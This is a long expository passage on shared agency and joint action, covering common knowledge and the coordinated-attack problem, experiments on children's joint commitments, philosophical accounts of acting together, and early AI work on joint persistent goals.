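The system keeps five lists of objects and their attributes, such as their locations. For each of the two people, one list records what that person believes and another records what that person thinks the other believes. The fifth list, the common mind, records what the two share openly.

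In one of the videos, a man puts a teddy bear on a desk and leaves the room. The other person hides the bear in a bag. When the man comes back, he can't find it and spreads his hands, and the other person pretends to be just as puzzled. While the man is outside, his list should still have the bear on the desk. The other person's list should have it in the bag, but their estimate of the man's beliefs should have it on the desk. If the two of them had looked at the bear together before he left, the common mind would also have recorded it on the desk.

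Without a fifth list, the model would need a list for what the man thinks the other person thinks he believes, then another for the next level, with no natural place to stop. Fan and colleagues cite research suggesting that people rarely go beyond one or two levels, so their model stops after the second and uses the fifth list for whatever is fully open between the two people.

To train and test the system, they recorded 12 participants in 88 videos, about 73 minutes in all. The participants knew their task and which kinds of nonverbal communication they could use, but they had no script. They wore camera glasses, and one pair also tracked the wearer's gaze. Volunteers then labelled each moment when an object entered, changed in or dropped out of one of the five minds. Forty of the videos contain a false belief about the world, and 13 contain a false belief about somebody's belief.

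Fan and colleagues kept 26 videos for testing and scored predictions with the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a system finds most of the real changes and reports few false ones. Their system averaged 0.375 over the five minds, compared with 0.244 for the best of the simpler neural networks and 0.102 for random guessing. It did worst on the common mind, where it scored 0.299. Two of the simpler networks scored 0.250 there, about what a program would get by always predicting "no change". Changes to the common mind were hard to predict partly because they were so rare. The volunteers marked only 204, all while the two people were attending to something together, against more than 142,000 labels of no change.

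In a second test, 33 people watched videos and chose the set of still frames that best summarised each one. The system had picked the frames where somebody's beliefs seemed to change most, and people clearly preferred these to frames from three leading summarising programs of the time.

As computer vision, this work is now mainly of historical interest. Its common mind is also limited to a list of objects and their locations. It has no goals or intentions, unlike the Imagined We, a model in which each partner infers what a single joint agent would want. The list belongs to a program that watches the two people in the video but doesn't do anything together with them, and its accuracy is not evidence that either person has such a list in mind.

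### Thinking as "we"

A psychologist might look for the common mind inside each participant. Shteynberg, Hirsh and colleagues, in *Theory of collective mind* (2023), define a theory of collective mind as the capacity to attribute one mental state to a group that includes oneself. Psychologists usually study theory of mind as the ability to notice where other people's beliefs differ from one's own, as when a child realises that Sally is wrong about where her marble is, whereas a theory of collective mind is about noticing where beliefs coincide. If two friends are looking at a tree, one could think, "I am aware that you are aware that I am aware of it." Shteynberg and colleagues propose that she can simply think, "We are aware of the tree," which has no further levels for her to be unsure about.

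They distinguish awareness of the world from awareness of the group's own state of mind, as in "We are aware that we like this tree." They claim that awareness of the world helps people cooperate when cooperation benefits each of them. They think awareness of the group's state of mind makes people more willing to cooperate when doing so leaves them worse off.

On their account, people are most likely to think in this way when they receive the same information at the same time. For example, people who post about a television show during the live broadcast use words like "we" and "us" more than people who post afterwards. The best evidence on cooperation comes from a Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone gets the worst result. About one in five players cooperated when the experimenters told them the payoffs privately, compared with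 more than four in five when the experimenters announced the payoffs publicly. Players who were told privately that their partner knew the payoffs, and that their partner knew they knew them too, still cooperated significantly less than players who heard the public announcement.

This shows that public information matters, but it is weaker evidence that people represent a collective mind. Someone who thought only in terms of "I" and "you" would also have more reason to expect others to cooperate after a public announcement, and in a Stag Hunt that expectation is enough reason to cooperate.

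A second experiment, which used a Prisoner's Dilemma, is harder to explain this way. In that game, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Pairs who had the same reaction to an inkblot cooperated considerably less if they experienced it ten seconds apart than if they experienced it together. Confidence about the partner's choice gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate in this game, so something else must have changed. The pairs may have gained a sense of "us", or they may have liked each other more after reacting in unison. Shteynberg and colleagues list how best to manipulate and measure these representations directly as an open question.

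They also accept that a representation of a collective mind can be inaccurate. In Searle's example, a man mistakenly thinks he is helping a stranger push her car. Similarly, someone can think "we are aware of the tree" while her friend is looking at his phone. Thinking as "we" removes the doubt about what the other person knows, even when that doubt is justified.

### Why messages never produce common knowledge

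Common knowledge is a stricter notion of what partners can have in common. It requires that everyone knows something, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) contrasts it with shared knowledge, which stops at some level. If Ruth and Karim each notice on their own that the copying has failed, they have shared knowledge of the failure to depth one. If each also knows that the other noticed, they have it to depth two.

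The coordinated-attack problem is the standard argument that a few levels are not as good as infinitely many. Two allied generals, Anna and Boris, are camped on opposite sides of a valley with the enemy between them. They will win if they both attack at dawn, but a general who attacks alone will lose their whole army. Neither will attack without being certain that the other will. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may catch any messenger who crosses the valley.

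Anna sends Boris the message "Attack at dawn", and it arrives. Both generals now know the plan. But Anna doesn't know that her messenger got through, so she won't attack.

Boris realises this and sends a confirmation, which also arrives. Anna now knows that Boris knows the plan. But Boris can't tell whether his confirmation reached her. If it didn't, Anna will stay in her camp, waiting to hear from him, and Boris won't risk attacking alone.

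Anna therefore confirms that she received the confirmation. Boris gets this third message and knows that Anna knows that he knows. But Anna doesn't know whether the third message arrived. If it was lost, Boris is still wondering whether his confirmation reached her, and we have just seen that he won't attack in that position, so Anna won't attack.

A fourth message would settle Anna's doubt but leave Boris with a new one. No number of messages is enough. If some number were, there would be a smallest such number. Whoever sent the last of those messages couldn't tell whether it had arrived. If it hadn't, fewer messages would have arrived than the minimum needed for a safe attack. The sender would have to allow for this and stay put, so that number wouldn't be enough. Bolander and colleagues give this proof for two hikers who text each other over an unreliable network about where to spend the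 night.

Real generals might accept a small risk and attack after three or four messages. Bolander and colleagues cite a game by the economist Ariel Rubinstein in which perfectly rational players can't reason this way. When an expected confirmation doesn't come, a player's own last message is slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply, because the reply can be lost only if the message first arrived. If the penalty for acting alone is large enough, a rational player therefore chooses the safe option, however many messages have arrived.

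To find out what people do in such situations, Bolander and colleagues designed a game called the Canteen Dilemma. Two coworkers arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. Each wants to have coffee in the canteen, but only if the other comes too and both arrived before 9:00. Otherwise they should go to their offices. The players chose without communicating and also stated how confident they were that their choices would match. Each player started with a bonus, and a player who declared the highest confidence lost one cent of it if both went to the canteen in time, two cents if both went to their offices, and $9.21 if they made different choices.

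Suppose you arrive at 8:50. Your colleague may have arrived at 9:00 and gone to the office, so the canteen isn't safe. If you arrive at 8:40, your colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and reasoned as you just did, so the canteen isn't safe then either. The same argument applies at 8:30 and at every earlier time. The players can eliminate the risk of a mismatch only by always going to their offices, which would have left each with $9.80 of the original $10 after ten rounds.

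Of the 802 participants, 680 played up to ten rounds online for money, and 122 students in Denmark played up to 30 rounds without pay. The online players kept an average of $2.36, and only 14% of the pairs finished ten rounds with any bonus left. Participants chose the canteen about 90% of the time at 8:40 and about half the time at 8:50. These rates hardly changed over the rounds, even though mismatches were expensive.

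A player who understands the argument may still go to the canteen at 8:20, because she may reasonably doubt that her colleague understands it. The answers participants gave after the game are therefore better evidence that they missed the argument. When asked to imagine that they could agree in advance on a time at which the canteen was safe, fewer than 4% answered that no such time exists. And 89% thought that after arriving at 8:10, they and their colleague would have common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00, though some may have taken "common knowledge" in its everyday sense.

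These answers are a problem for the view that the confidence that comes with thinking as "we" is knowledge. The players were confident that they knew something together, and most of them lost their bonus because of it.

### Common ground

Most people who act together don't face the generals' problem and can manage with something less demanding, which the psychologist Herbert Clark called common ground. *Common Ground Provides a Mental Shortcut in Agent-Agent Interaction* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2024) follows Clark in defining it as information people share about a situation, together with access to the knowledge that they both have it. People have some common ground just by being human, since they all need food and sleep. They have more if they grew up in the same country or share an interest, and they add to it as they interact, a process called grounding. When Ruth mentions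 the two date formats and Karim says "got it", they have grounded the fact and can rely on it from then on.

Researchers disagree about whether this brings the hierarchy back. Some argue that to realise they have common ground, people must know that the other knows that they know, and so on up to about the fifth level. Van der Meulen and colleagues agree with Clark that this isn't necessary. For example, drivers in the same country keep to the same side of the road without thinking about one another's beliefs. They wonder what another driver knows only when a car comes towards them on the wrong side. On this view, people assume common ground by default and turn to theory of mind when the assumption fails.

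Van der Meulen and colleagues tested the idea with pairs of simple programs that play a cooperative card game. The players have to get rid of 98 numbered cards in ascending and descending order without revealing their hands. Each program adjusts how readily it plays cards to fit its partner. When its partner's behaviour and the score stop changing, it assumes common ground and stops adjusting. Scores settled between 87 and 90. But when a program assumed common ground too early, play gradually declined until each program was playing for itself.

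Common ground in this simulation is little more than a rule for when to stop learning, so the result is not direct evidence about people. But it illustrates a difficulty with the shortcut. Partners can stop keeping track of each other only if they have the common ground they assume, and they cannot check whether they have it without keeping track of each other.

### Does joint action need common knowledge?

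Bratman's 1993 conditions for a shared intention included common knowledge of the participants' intentions. But common knowledge is not enough to make people partners. Ayesha and Ahmed, who tilted the same table towards different targets, could have had common knowledge of everything relevant without acting together. Common knowledge may not be necessary for partnership either.

Blomberg (2016), in *Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency*, complains that most reductionists, who like Bratman build shared intentions out of ordinary individual ones, have taken the common knowledge condition for granted. He argues that people don't need common knowledge to be jointly responsible for what they do, or to treat one another as partners rather than tools. He considers three arguments for the condition and concludes that two fail, while the third is intuitively compelling but uses premises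 that a reductionist can't accept. In a related chapter, *An Account of Boeschian Cooperative Behaviour* (2015), he argues that either the condition is unnecessary or reductionist theories fail to explain intentional joint action.

His counterexample depends on a false belief. As Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) summarise it in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, someone may wrongly believe that the others don't share his intention, as long as what he thinks they intend would still lead them to do what he needs. Suppose Ruth and Karim each intend to move the records together, but each wrongly thinks the other only wants to please their manager. They could still divide up the work, pass on what they find and help each other. They seem to be moving the records together, though neither knows what the other intends.

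The example doesn't refute Bratman, because he offers only sufficient conditions. He can also explain what common knowledge contributes. When people bargain over how to do something, they can't appeal to an intention they don't know they share. And if the manager lost interest in the migration, Ruth and Karim might each give it up because each would expect the other to stop. Common knowledge would make their shared intention more stable. But this doesn't show that they had no shared intention before the manager lost interest, so Blomberg's objection still counts against treating common knowledge as necessary.

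Friedenberg and Halpern focus on beliefs about what others will do rather than what they intend. Earlier models of teamwork, including Levesque, Cohen and Nunes's, required common belief that everyone would do their part. Common belief has the same endless levels as common knowledge, but the beliefs may be false. Friedenberg and Halpern argue that joint action doesn't require common belief unless the partners have to act at the same time, as Anna and Boris did.

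In their example, General Y finds an enemy force she is too weak to defeat. She knows that General Z will arrive at noon the next day, after Y has to leave. As her training recommends, she sets traps to block the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier behind to tell Z about them. At 11:30 the next morning, she gets a false report that the enemy has captured Z, and she gives up hope. Z arrives at noon, learns about the traps, and attacks. The traps stop the enemy from escaping. The two generals defeat the enemy together, but they don't have common belief at any one time, because Z doesn't know about the enemy before noon and Y thinks from 11:30 that Z will never come.

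Y and Z did have the right beliefs when they acted. When Y set the traps, she believed that Z would attack. When Z attacked, he believed that Y had set the traps and had expected him to attack, and so on. Friedenberg and Halpern call this action-stamped common belief. Here φ is the claim that all members do their part whenever they are supposed to, and Eφ means that whenever a member acts towards the plan, that member believes φ. The group has action-stamped common belief in φ if Eφ, EEφ, EEEφ and all further repetitions are true.

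Friedenberg and Halpern prove that this is equivalent to the simpler requirement that, in every situation in their model, any member who acts towards the plan believes φ. The infinite levels follow because the requirement covers every situation that a member considers possible. When Y sets her traps, she considers various ways the next day might go, and in all of them Z acts only if he believes φ. So she believes that he will believe it when he acts, and we can repeat this step indefinitely.

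So nobody has to think through endless levels of belief, but the requirement is stronger than it looks. If Y thought that Z might attack on a hunch, without believing that Y had done her part, the requirement would fail in a situation Y considers possible. The theorem concerns only the participants' beliefs, and Friedenberg and Halpern don't claim that joint action consists only of such beliefs. People who merely exploit one another's predictable behaviour might have them too.

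They think the difference would matter for robots. In a hypothetical case, rescuers enter a collapsed building and brace the roof so that a robot can lift it off piece by piece. Bracing the roof makes it more dangerous for them to leave. They expect the robot within three hours, but it takes about eight to arrive. By then the rescuers may have lost hope, and the robot has to allow for that. If its designers made common belief a condition of joint action, it would not start, and everyone inside would have to wait a week for heavier machinery. If they required only action-stamped common belief, it could begin at once, because when the rescuers braced the roof, they expected it to come.

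Some joint actions may not need even this weaker condition. Friedenberg and Halpern agree with Ludwig that people can sometimes cooperate without being sure the others will do their part. For example, two strangers might push a stalled car together while each suspects the other is about to give up.

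## How much thought does acting together require?

Friedenberg and Halpern's two generals defeat the enemy without common belief, but each still has to form a view about what the other will believe when the other acts. An eighteen-month-old can hardly do that, but she can play a simple game with an adult, and if he stops, she will try to get him to continue. Either she isn't acting together with him in the full sense, or acting together takes less thought than most philosophers have supposed.

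### Tomasello's theory

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues have done much of the research on how children come to act together. Since the early 2000s he has argued that only humans have shared intentionality. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, his theory holds that two people have a joint goal if each has the goal of acting together with the other and it is common ground between them that they share this goal.

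Suppose two children carry a bench across a playground. One walks backwards while the other steers, and they have to fit these roles together. They also attend jointly to whatever matters for the goal. Both watch the kerb ahead, and the child with the better view warns the other. Because either of them might wander off, they may begin with a joint commitment, in which one suggests moving the bench and the other says "Sure". Each may then rebuke the other for not doing their part, or for taking more than a fair share of whatever they gain. Tomasello takes the idea of joint commitment from Gilbert, but he treats it as a way to protect a joint goal, whereas Gilbert thinks people can't share an intention without it.

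The cooperation described so far is between partners who deal with each other directly, which Tomasello calls joint intentionality. He calls the next step, in cultural groups, collective intentionality. Members who have never met have no shared history to rely on, so they follow conventions, including a common language. They also hold one another to the group's norms. Adults teach children how one ought to do things, the children conform and later correct others, and over many generations the group's tools and symbols become more complex.

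*Rethinking Human Development and the Shared Intentionality Hypothesis* (Moll, Nichols and Mackey, 2020) describes the timetable Tomasello proposes for children. Joint intentionality begins at about nine months, when infants start to share attention to objects with adults. Collective intentionality follows at about three years, when children commit themselves to a "we" and protest if someone breaks the commitment. Tomasello thinks these abilities mature on a schedule but also need the right experience. In his view, practice cannot produce joint attention in a six-month-old, and a child who never had the chance to share attention would lose the ability.

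*Cooperative Breeding and the Evolutionary Origins of Shared Intentionality* (Planer, 2023) summarises Tomasello's explanation of how these abilities evolved. Once our ancestors depended on one another to forage, and especially to hunt large animals, they did better if they could plan together, switch roles, help a partner in trouble and divide the meat so that everyone would hunt again. This explains why adults have the abilities, but not why they appear in infants, who won't hunt for many years. Tomasello and Ivan González-Cabrera therefore added a second pressure. Human mothers rely on other people to help raise their children, and infants who were good at engaging adults would have received more care. On this account, infants want to share pleasant feelings from about six weeks. At about nine months, this motive combines with the ability to understand others' goals, which all great apes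 have, to produce shared intentionality.

Planer objects that these two ingredients aren't enough. Tomasello himself holds that sharing attention involves thinking about what the other person thinks about one's own thoughts. There is little evidence that other apes can do this, so giving an ape an infant's warmth would not enable it to share attention. Planer proposes that the ability first evolved in adults who foraged together, and that the competition for care then caused it to develop earlier, in infancy. This changes only the account of when the ability evolved. If sharing attention requires that kind of thinking, one-year-olds must still be capable of it.

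### What children do when a partner stops

A child who shares a joint goal with her partner should care whether he is still playing, while a child who merely enjoys the game might not. Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative activities in young children and chimpanzees*, tested this with children aged 18 to 24 months and three young chimpanzees. Each took part in four activities with a human adult, some problem-solving tasks and some social games, and the adult stopped at a set point in each. Every child tried at least once to get him to rejoin by communicating with him. None of the chimpanzees did, and they took no interest in the social games.

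The experiment included only three chimpanzees. The adult was human, like the children, so the experiment doesn't show how chimpanzees treat another chimpanzee that stops. Even the children's behaviour has two explanations. A child might want to resume what she and the adult were doing together, or she might have noticed that the toy moves when he is involved and want it to move again. Warneken and colleagues write only that the attempts "perhaps" suggest a shared goal.

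A later experiment separates these explanations better by varying whether the child and the adult had agreed to play. In *Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments* (2009), Maria Gräfenhain, Tanya Behne, Malinda Carpenter and Tomasello had an adult play with 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. In one condition, the adult suggested a game and the child agreed. In the other, the adult simply joined in with what the child was already doing. Then the adult stopped playing. The three-year-olds waited for her or tried to bring her back significantly more often if they had agreed to play. The two-year-olds reacted much the same way in both conditions.

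If the three-year-olds had wanted the adult back only because she made the game more fun, the agreement shouldn't have mattered. Gräfenhain and her colleagues also looked at how children themselves leave a joint activity. From about the age of three, children seemed to understand that someone acting together with a partner must either continue or take leave in some way, which is what Rom wanted Queenie to understand on the way to the shops. They also seemed to understand that someone merely playing alongside another person need not do either.

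Agreements also change how three-year-olds behave during a task. In *Three-year-olds' understanding of the consequences of joint commitments*, Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello (2013) had some children commit to assembling a puzzle with a puppet, while the others worked on one puzzle and the puppet worked on another. The children who had made the commitment were more likely to wait for the puppet when they went to fetch something, to help it without being asked, and to take over its role when necessary.

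Another test is whether a child keeps working after she has her own reward but her partner does not. Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2019), in *Three- and 5-year-old children's understanding of how to dissolve a joint commitment*, summarise such an experiment by Katharina Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello. Three-year-olds helped their partner get a reward more often if the two had been collaborating, but collaboration made no difference for two-year-olds. In an earlier experiment, three-year-olds, unlike two-year-olds, were more likely to divide rewards fairly after working together than after working side by side. Kachel and colleagues interpret these results to mean that collaboration by itself tends to create a sense of "we", and with it a sense that partners deserve special treatment.

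Children therefore seem to change between the ages of two and three, and this bears on the dispute between Bratman and Gilbert. Two-year-olds play with partners and try to re-engage them, but in these experiments they show no sign of thinking that an agreement affects what a partner should do. If they are acting together anyway, people can act together without recognising obligations to each other, as Bratman holds. Gilbert could answer that two-year-olds don't yet act together in her sense, but she would then need another name for what they do, since it is clearly more than playing side by side.

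### Do other apes act together?

Some researchers think Tomasello underestimates apes. Comparative studies suggest that great apes, especially chimpanzees and orangutans, may form joint agencies, make joint commitments, attend jointly and have their own conventions and norms (Heesen and Fröhlich 2022, cited in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Other researchers point to chimpanzees that hunt in groups and appear to take different roles and respond to one another.

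The encyclopedia answers that if apes really do all of this, it is unclear why they have not created cultural artifacts and practices like ours. This is a reasonable challenge to the claim that apes have the whole of shared intentionality, but it has much less force against the more modest claim that two chimpanzees can have a joint goal. On Tomasello's own theory, complex culture comes from groups with conventions, norms and teaching, rather than from joint goals between pairs. Chimpanzees might have joint goals without having such groups.

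Moll and her colleagues accept that shared intentionality sets humans apart, but they think Tomasello has moved the point at which it does so. Experiments have shown that apes can take another's perspective in basic ways, infer mental states to a degree, and help others in some contexts. In response, Tomasello and others have located the human difference in increasingly advanced abilities, which critics call "raising the bar". Scientists can reasonably revise a theory when the evidence changes, but if the bar can always go up, no discovery about apes will count against human uniqueness.

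Moll and colleagues also point out that researchers have often compared human infants with juvenile or adult apes, so any difference might be due to age rather than species.

Moll and her colleagues object mainly to what Tomasello says about children. He holds that one- and two-year-olds do not yet relate to others as "second persons", partners who can make claims on each other. They reply that infants want a response from other people long before they can rebuke anyone. At two or three months, infants smile and coo at adults and get upset if an adult answers with a blank face. By about a year, they look at an object with someone else and exchange a knowing smile about it. It seems arbitrary to deny that such infants treat the adult as a partner.

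Moll and her colleagues doubt that three-year-olds think in terms of "us" and "them". In one experiment they cite, each child had to fill a stick with beads before a competitor did. The child could win only by using beads from a pile that the competitor also needed, but three-year-olds concentrated on filling their own sticks and took beads from a pile that made no difference to the competitor. A child who learns from her mother how to prepare a potato also takes it to be *the* right way, not the way *our* people do it. If this is correct, three-year-olds can care about rules and agreements without having any clear idea of the group the rules belong to.

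### Why toddlers are a problem for Bratman

Warneken's toddlers were at least two years too young to pass the test about Sally's marble, but Bratman's conditions seem to require much thought about minds. Carpenter (2009) lists some prerequisites for joint action as Bratman and Gilbert describe it. The partners must understand each other's goals and intentions, what they know in common, and what they have committed to, and they must be able to help each other.

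We should be careful about how large we take the gap to be. A child might fail the test about Sally and still understand what people are trying to do, because it is easier to see that someone wants a marble than that she is wrong about where it is. The harder parts of Bratman's account are the nested intentions. Each partner intends the activity to come about through the other's intention, which is partly about the first partner's intention, and all of this is common knowledge between them.

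Wilby (2020), in *Modest Sociality, Minimal Cooperation and Natural Intersubjectivity*, distinguishes two usual responses to the problem. Some philosophers say that what infants do is not shared agency. Others say that it is, but that we need a different model of how they do it. Bratman can accept the second response, since he claims only that his conditions are sufficient, but he would then need to give some idea of what shared agency in toddlers has in common with shared agency in a string quartet. If toddlers can be partners without satisfying Bratman's conditions, an AI agent's failure to satisfy them would not show that it can't be a partner.

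A less demanding account could easily require too little, so the accounts below should still distinguish the two friends on Fifth Avenue from the man who happens to be walking beside them. The pair of strangers who block the aisle of a plane is a harder test.

### Pacherie: reasoning as a team

The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie builds what she calls "shared intention lite" out of team reasoning. Suppose two friends lose each other in a market. Each could wait by the fountain or in the car park, and both would rather meet by the fountain. If each asks, "Where should I go?", the answer is wherever the other is going, and the other is asking the same question. A team reasoner instead asks which combination of actions would be best for them both. The best combination is for both to go to the fountain, so she does her part by going there.

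The lecture slides *From Team Reasoning to Shared Intention* give Pacherie's conditions for sharing an intention. Two people share an intention to do something if each thinks of himself as a member of a team with the other and believes that the other does too. Each must also reason that doing it is the best choice for the team, and intend to do his part for that reason. On Pacherie's account, people come to think of themselves as a team automatically, not by choice, when the situation contains the right cues.

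This account passes both tests. The man on Fifth Avenue doesn't think of himself and the friends as a team. The strangers on the plane don't think of themselves as a team either, since each is merely taking advantage of the other's refusal to move.

The slides give a possible counterexample. Suppose two people each think of the pair as a team but doubt that the other does. Each does his part anyway, because there is a small chance that the other will too and because it will make him look like a good team player. Each could reasonably deny that they share an intention. Pacherie rules this case out by requiring each to believe that the other identifies with the team, and she thinks this belief comes by default with the identification. But each might also doubt that the other has reasoned as a team member, or that he will do his part. If we required beliefs about these too, the account would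 no longer be very "lite". It already requires quite a lot of a toddler, who would have to compare the combinations of actions available to the pair and decide which was best.

### Butterfill: sharing a goal

The philosopher Stephen Butterfill requires less. Asarnow's *Shared Agency without Shared Intention* describes Butterfill's idea as follows. Agents have a shared goal when they coordinate their actions around an outcome that they are to achieve as a common effect of their efforts. A toddler can do this when she holds one end of a blanket while an adult lifts the other. She needs to see what the adult is trying to bring about, but she doesn't need any view about what he thinks she intends.

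In later work with Corrado Sinigaglia, Butterfill drops even more requirements. People's actions have a collective goal, on this account, if some state, structure or situation coordinates them in a way that makes a certain outcome likely. The coordination might come from intentions or from something much simpler. Butterfill and Sinigaglia leave open whether other accounts of shared agency are equally good.

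The man on Fifth Avenue does not share the friends' goal, since he isn't trying to walk with them. The strangers on the plane are a harder case. Both want the aisle blocked, both can see that it will take the two of them, and each stays put because the other does. They seem to have a shared goal, but they don't seem to be acting together as the two sisters are. Butterfill could accept this and say that a shared goal is only one part of fuller kinds of joint action. That would be plausible for toddlers, but it means we can't explain what the strangers lack by appealing to a shared goal alone.

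### Asarnow: acting together without planning ahead

For Bratman, intentions are parts of plans. Samuel Asarnow points out that some agents, probably including small children and many nonhuman animals, don't plan in this way, and asks whether they can share agency. To find out, he imagines a series of creatures, each with one more ability than the last.

The simplest creature has beliefs and desires, but no desires about what others do and no theory of mind. Two such creatures can walk down Fifth Avenue in parallel, as strangers do, each believing that both are walking and each wanting above all to walk, given that the other is walking.

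The next creature also wants the *other* one to walk, which Asarnow calls a taste for sociality. A creature with this taste may encourage its companion to keep walking or clear things out of its way. It can also want each of them to walk only as long as the other does.

A third creature has desires about its partner's mind. It wants the other to walk because the other wants to, which rules out kidnapping. It also wants each of them to respond to what the other does and desires, and to avoid doing anything incompatible with what the other most wants. When two such creatures openly believe that they both have these desires, they satisfy a close parallel to each of Bratman's conditions without having any plans.

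The creatures couldn't organise a party together, because they don't plan, but Asarnow argues that this doesn't rule out shared agency. In one of Bratman's own examples, two people meet by chance on 65th Street, walk and chat, and part at 59th. They walk together although neither was disposed to plan anything further with the other. If these two people share agency, the creatures do too.

An obvious worry is that desires can easily change. A planner who drops an intention for no reason is irrational, but a creature whose desires change has made no mistake. Asarnow first replies that planners are often irrational and can still go for walks together. He then describes a fourth creature, which makes short-lived decisions about what to do now and would be irrational to reverse them while its beliefs and desires stayed the same. Two of these creatures could rely on each other for the length of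 a walk.

Asarnow shows convincingly that acting together doesn't require planning far ahead. His argument is less helpful with toddlers, because his third and fourth creatures must each believe that the conditions hold, believe that the other believes it, and so on. This is the kind of nesting that caused the problem, though he notes that the creatures may not need it if they can bargain without it. His second creature is closer to a toddler. It has no theory of mind, but it still differs from the man on Fifth Avenue because it cares whether its companion keeps walking.

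Asarnow's creatures also suggest what apes might lack, if anything. Apes may not have the taste for sociality, or they may recognise what others want without wanting others to want things. The first possibility fits the chimpanzees' indifference to Warneken's social games. But Asarnow presents no evidence for either and notes that researchers disagree about whether chimpanzees help others in the way that partners do.

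### Salomone-Sehr: following a common plan

Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, argues that participants can act together without wanting anything in common. In a ballet company of narcissists, for example, each dancer sticks to the steps she has learned and would gladly dance alone if the others failed to turn up. The dancers perform together without sharing an intention, since only the authoritarian choreographer intends the whole performance.

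Salomone-Sehr concludes that people act together if and only if their activities conform to a common plan and the plan helps explain why they *jointly* conform to it. A plan here is a description of a set of actions, the purposes they serve and how they depend on one another. The participants don't need to have the plan in mind. A dancer could even be acting together with others while believing she is performing a solo, because the choreographer has hidden them from her, though Salomone-Sehr concedes that such cases are marginal.

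The word "jointly" excludes coincidences. If two people happen to pick up litter on Malibu beach on the same day, they have the same aim but are not cleaning the beach together. Similarly, two people might each decide at random to carry out a plan for both of them to jump at once. The plan explains why each jumps, but nothing makes it likely that their jumps will coincide.

The plan must also explain the actions in the right way. Suppose a mother plans for her two children to tidy their rooms and mentions this to their father. This gives him the idea of making their son tidy his room as a punishment, and their daughter copies her brother. The mother's plan has caused both children to do what she planned, but they aren't carrying it out, so Salomone-Sehr requires a tighter connection between plan and action.

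The strangers on the plane probably fail this test, since no common plan led them both to stand in the aisle. The Fifth Avenue case is harder for the account. Salomone-Sehr describes a subway station where footprint stickers guide passengers along paths that keep them from colliding. On this account, passengers who follow the stickers are enacting a common plan and so are acting together, even if they never notice that there is a plan. But they are also strangers walking in parallel. The plan doesn't need a planner either, because Salomone-Sehr thinks that patterns of activity can also arise through a roughly Darwinian process of selection. The customs that keep people from bumping into each other on a pavement may well have arisen this way. If so, the man on Fifth Avenue is acting together with the two friends after all.

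Salomone-Sehr could say that all three are keeping the pavement passable together, while only the friends are taking a walk together. This preserves a difference, but it is now between two things people do together, not between acting together and acting side by side. Salomone-Sehr suggests that anyone who wants to reserve the phrase "shared agency" for shared intentions is quarrelling about a word. That may be partly true, but whatever we call it, we still need to explain why the friends care whether the other one is still there and the passengers don't.

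### Wilby: a partner who supplies the plan

All of these accounts explain acting together by something simple enough for a toddler to have. Michael Wilby focuses instead on the toddler's partner. Much of the evidence about young children comes from their interactions with adults, and an adult can do some of the thinking for both of them.

Wilby compares a shared plan to a wall chart that both partners can edit. The chart has boxes for the main task and smaller boxes for the steps, and the partners fill them in and tick them off as they go. They can only do this if they attend to things jointly. If we are making a sauce and I suspect you think I'm not paying attention, I will expect you to keep interfering and I will start to compensate, so we will soon get in each other's way.

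Adults usually start from the plan and work down to the steps, but a child starts from the steps. A child helping her father bake a cake may know that stirring is part of what they are doing without knowing what the other steps are or how they fit together. Her father treats the plan as if it were equally hers. He directs her attention to the bowl, corrects her and tells her what comes next. By taking part in many activities like this, she gradually learns what it is to share a plan.

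Wilby admits that the shared intention is, in a sense, an illusion, because the child doesn't yet have her half of it. His account easily excludes the man on Fifth Avenue, because nobody is holding a plan open for him. It also explains how a child who doesn't meet Bratman's conditions at first could come to meet them, which the other accounts mostly don't address.

But the adult can't supply everything. When the adult in Warneken's experiment stopped, the toddlers tried to get him to start again, so they contributed at least a wish that he would continue. By their second birthday, toddlers can also coordinate skilfully with children their own age, even in new situations, and then neither child can do the planning for both.

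## Why might cooperative AI need shared agency?

Wilby's father can treat his child as a partner before she is one, and she will grow into the role. A computer program won't grow into it unless somebody builds it to. Since about 1990, some AI researchers have tried to say exactly what they would have to build. Part of their motive was practical, since computers needed to get better at helping people, as Barbara Grosz argued in *Collaborative Systems* (1996). But they also took from philosophy the idea that helping someone as a partner takes more than coordination. We can write the resulting argument as two premises and a conclusion:

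1. When people cooperate, they rely on shared agency.
2. A machine that cooperates with people must have shared agency too, or at least model it.
3. So anyone who wants cooperative machines should build in one or the other.

Both premises are too strong as stated. The early work still best explains why someone would believe them, because it describes in detail what goes wrong when partners have only their own intentions.

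### Joint persistent goals

Levesque and colleagues begin with a convoy that breaks up. A drives ahead of B to lead the way until B knows how to get home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. But if A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the goal of leading B there, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. If B recognises the road, he may pull over to enjoy the scenery without considering A.

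More considerate drivers would have trouble too. When A makes an odd turn, B may wrongly conclude that A is lost and make other plans. When B stops with engine trouble, A may assume that B now knows the way and drive on. Even if A would stop for him, B may not know that, and so may be afraid to pull over.

To fix the problem in the convoy example, Levesque and colleagues start with one person's commitment. Someone has a persistent goal if she believes it hasn't been achieved, wants it to be, and keeps wanting this until she believes it has been achieved or never will be. She may also have a reason for the goal, and can drop the goal if she comes to think the reason no longer holds.

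The obvious joint definition treats the two drivers as one agent and replaces belief with mutual belief (another name for common belief), but it can require a driver to act irrationally. Both drivers must keep the goal until they mutually believe that it is achieved or impossible. If A alone discovers that it is impossible, he must therefore keep pursuing it, because there is no mutual belief yet.

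Levesque and colleagues therefore ask for something weaker from each partner. A has a *weak goal*, relative to B, if one of these is true:

- A doesn't believe the goal has been achieved, and wants it to be.
- A believes it has been achieved, and wants the two of them to mutually believe this.
- A believes it never will be, and wants the two of them to mutually believe that.

A and B have a *joint persistent goal* that p, for a reason q, if they mutually believe that p is not yet true and that each wants it to be. They must also go on mutually believing that each has at least the weak goal, until they mutually believe that p is true, that it never will be, or that q no longer holds. In symbols, without the agents' names:

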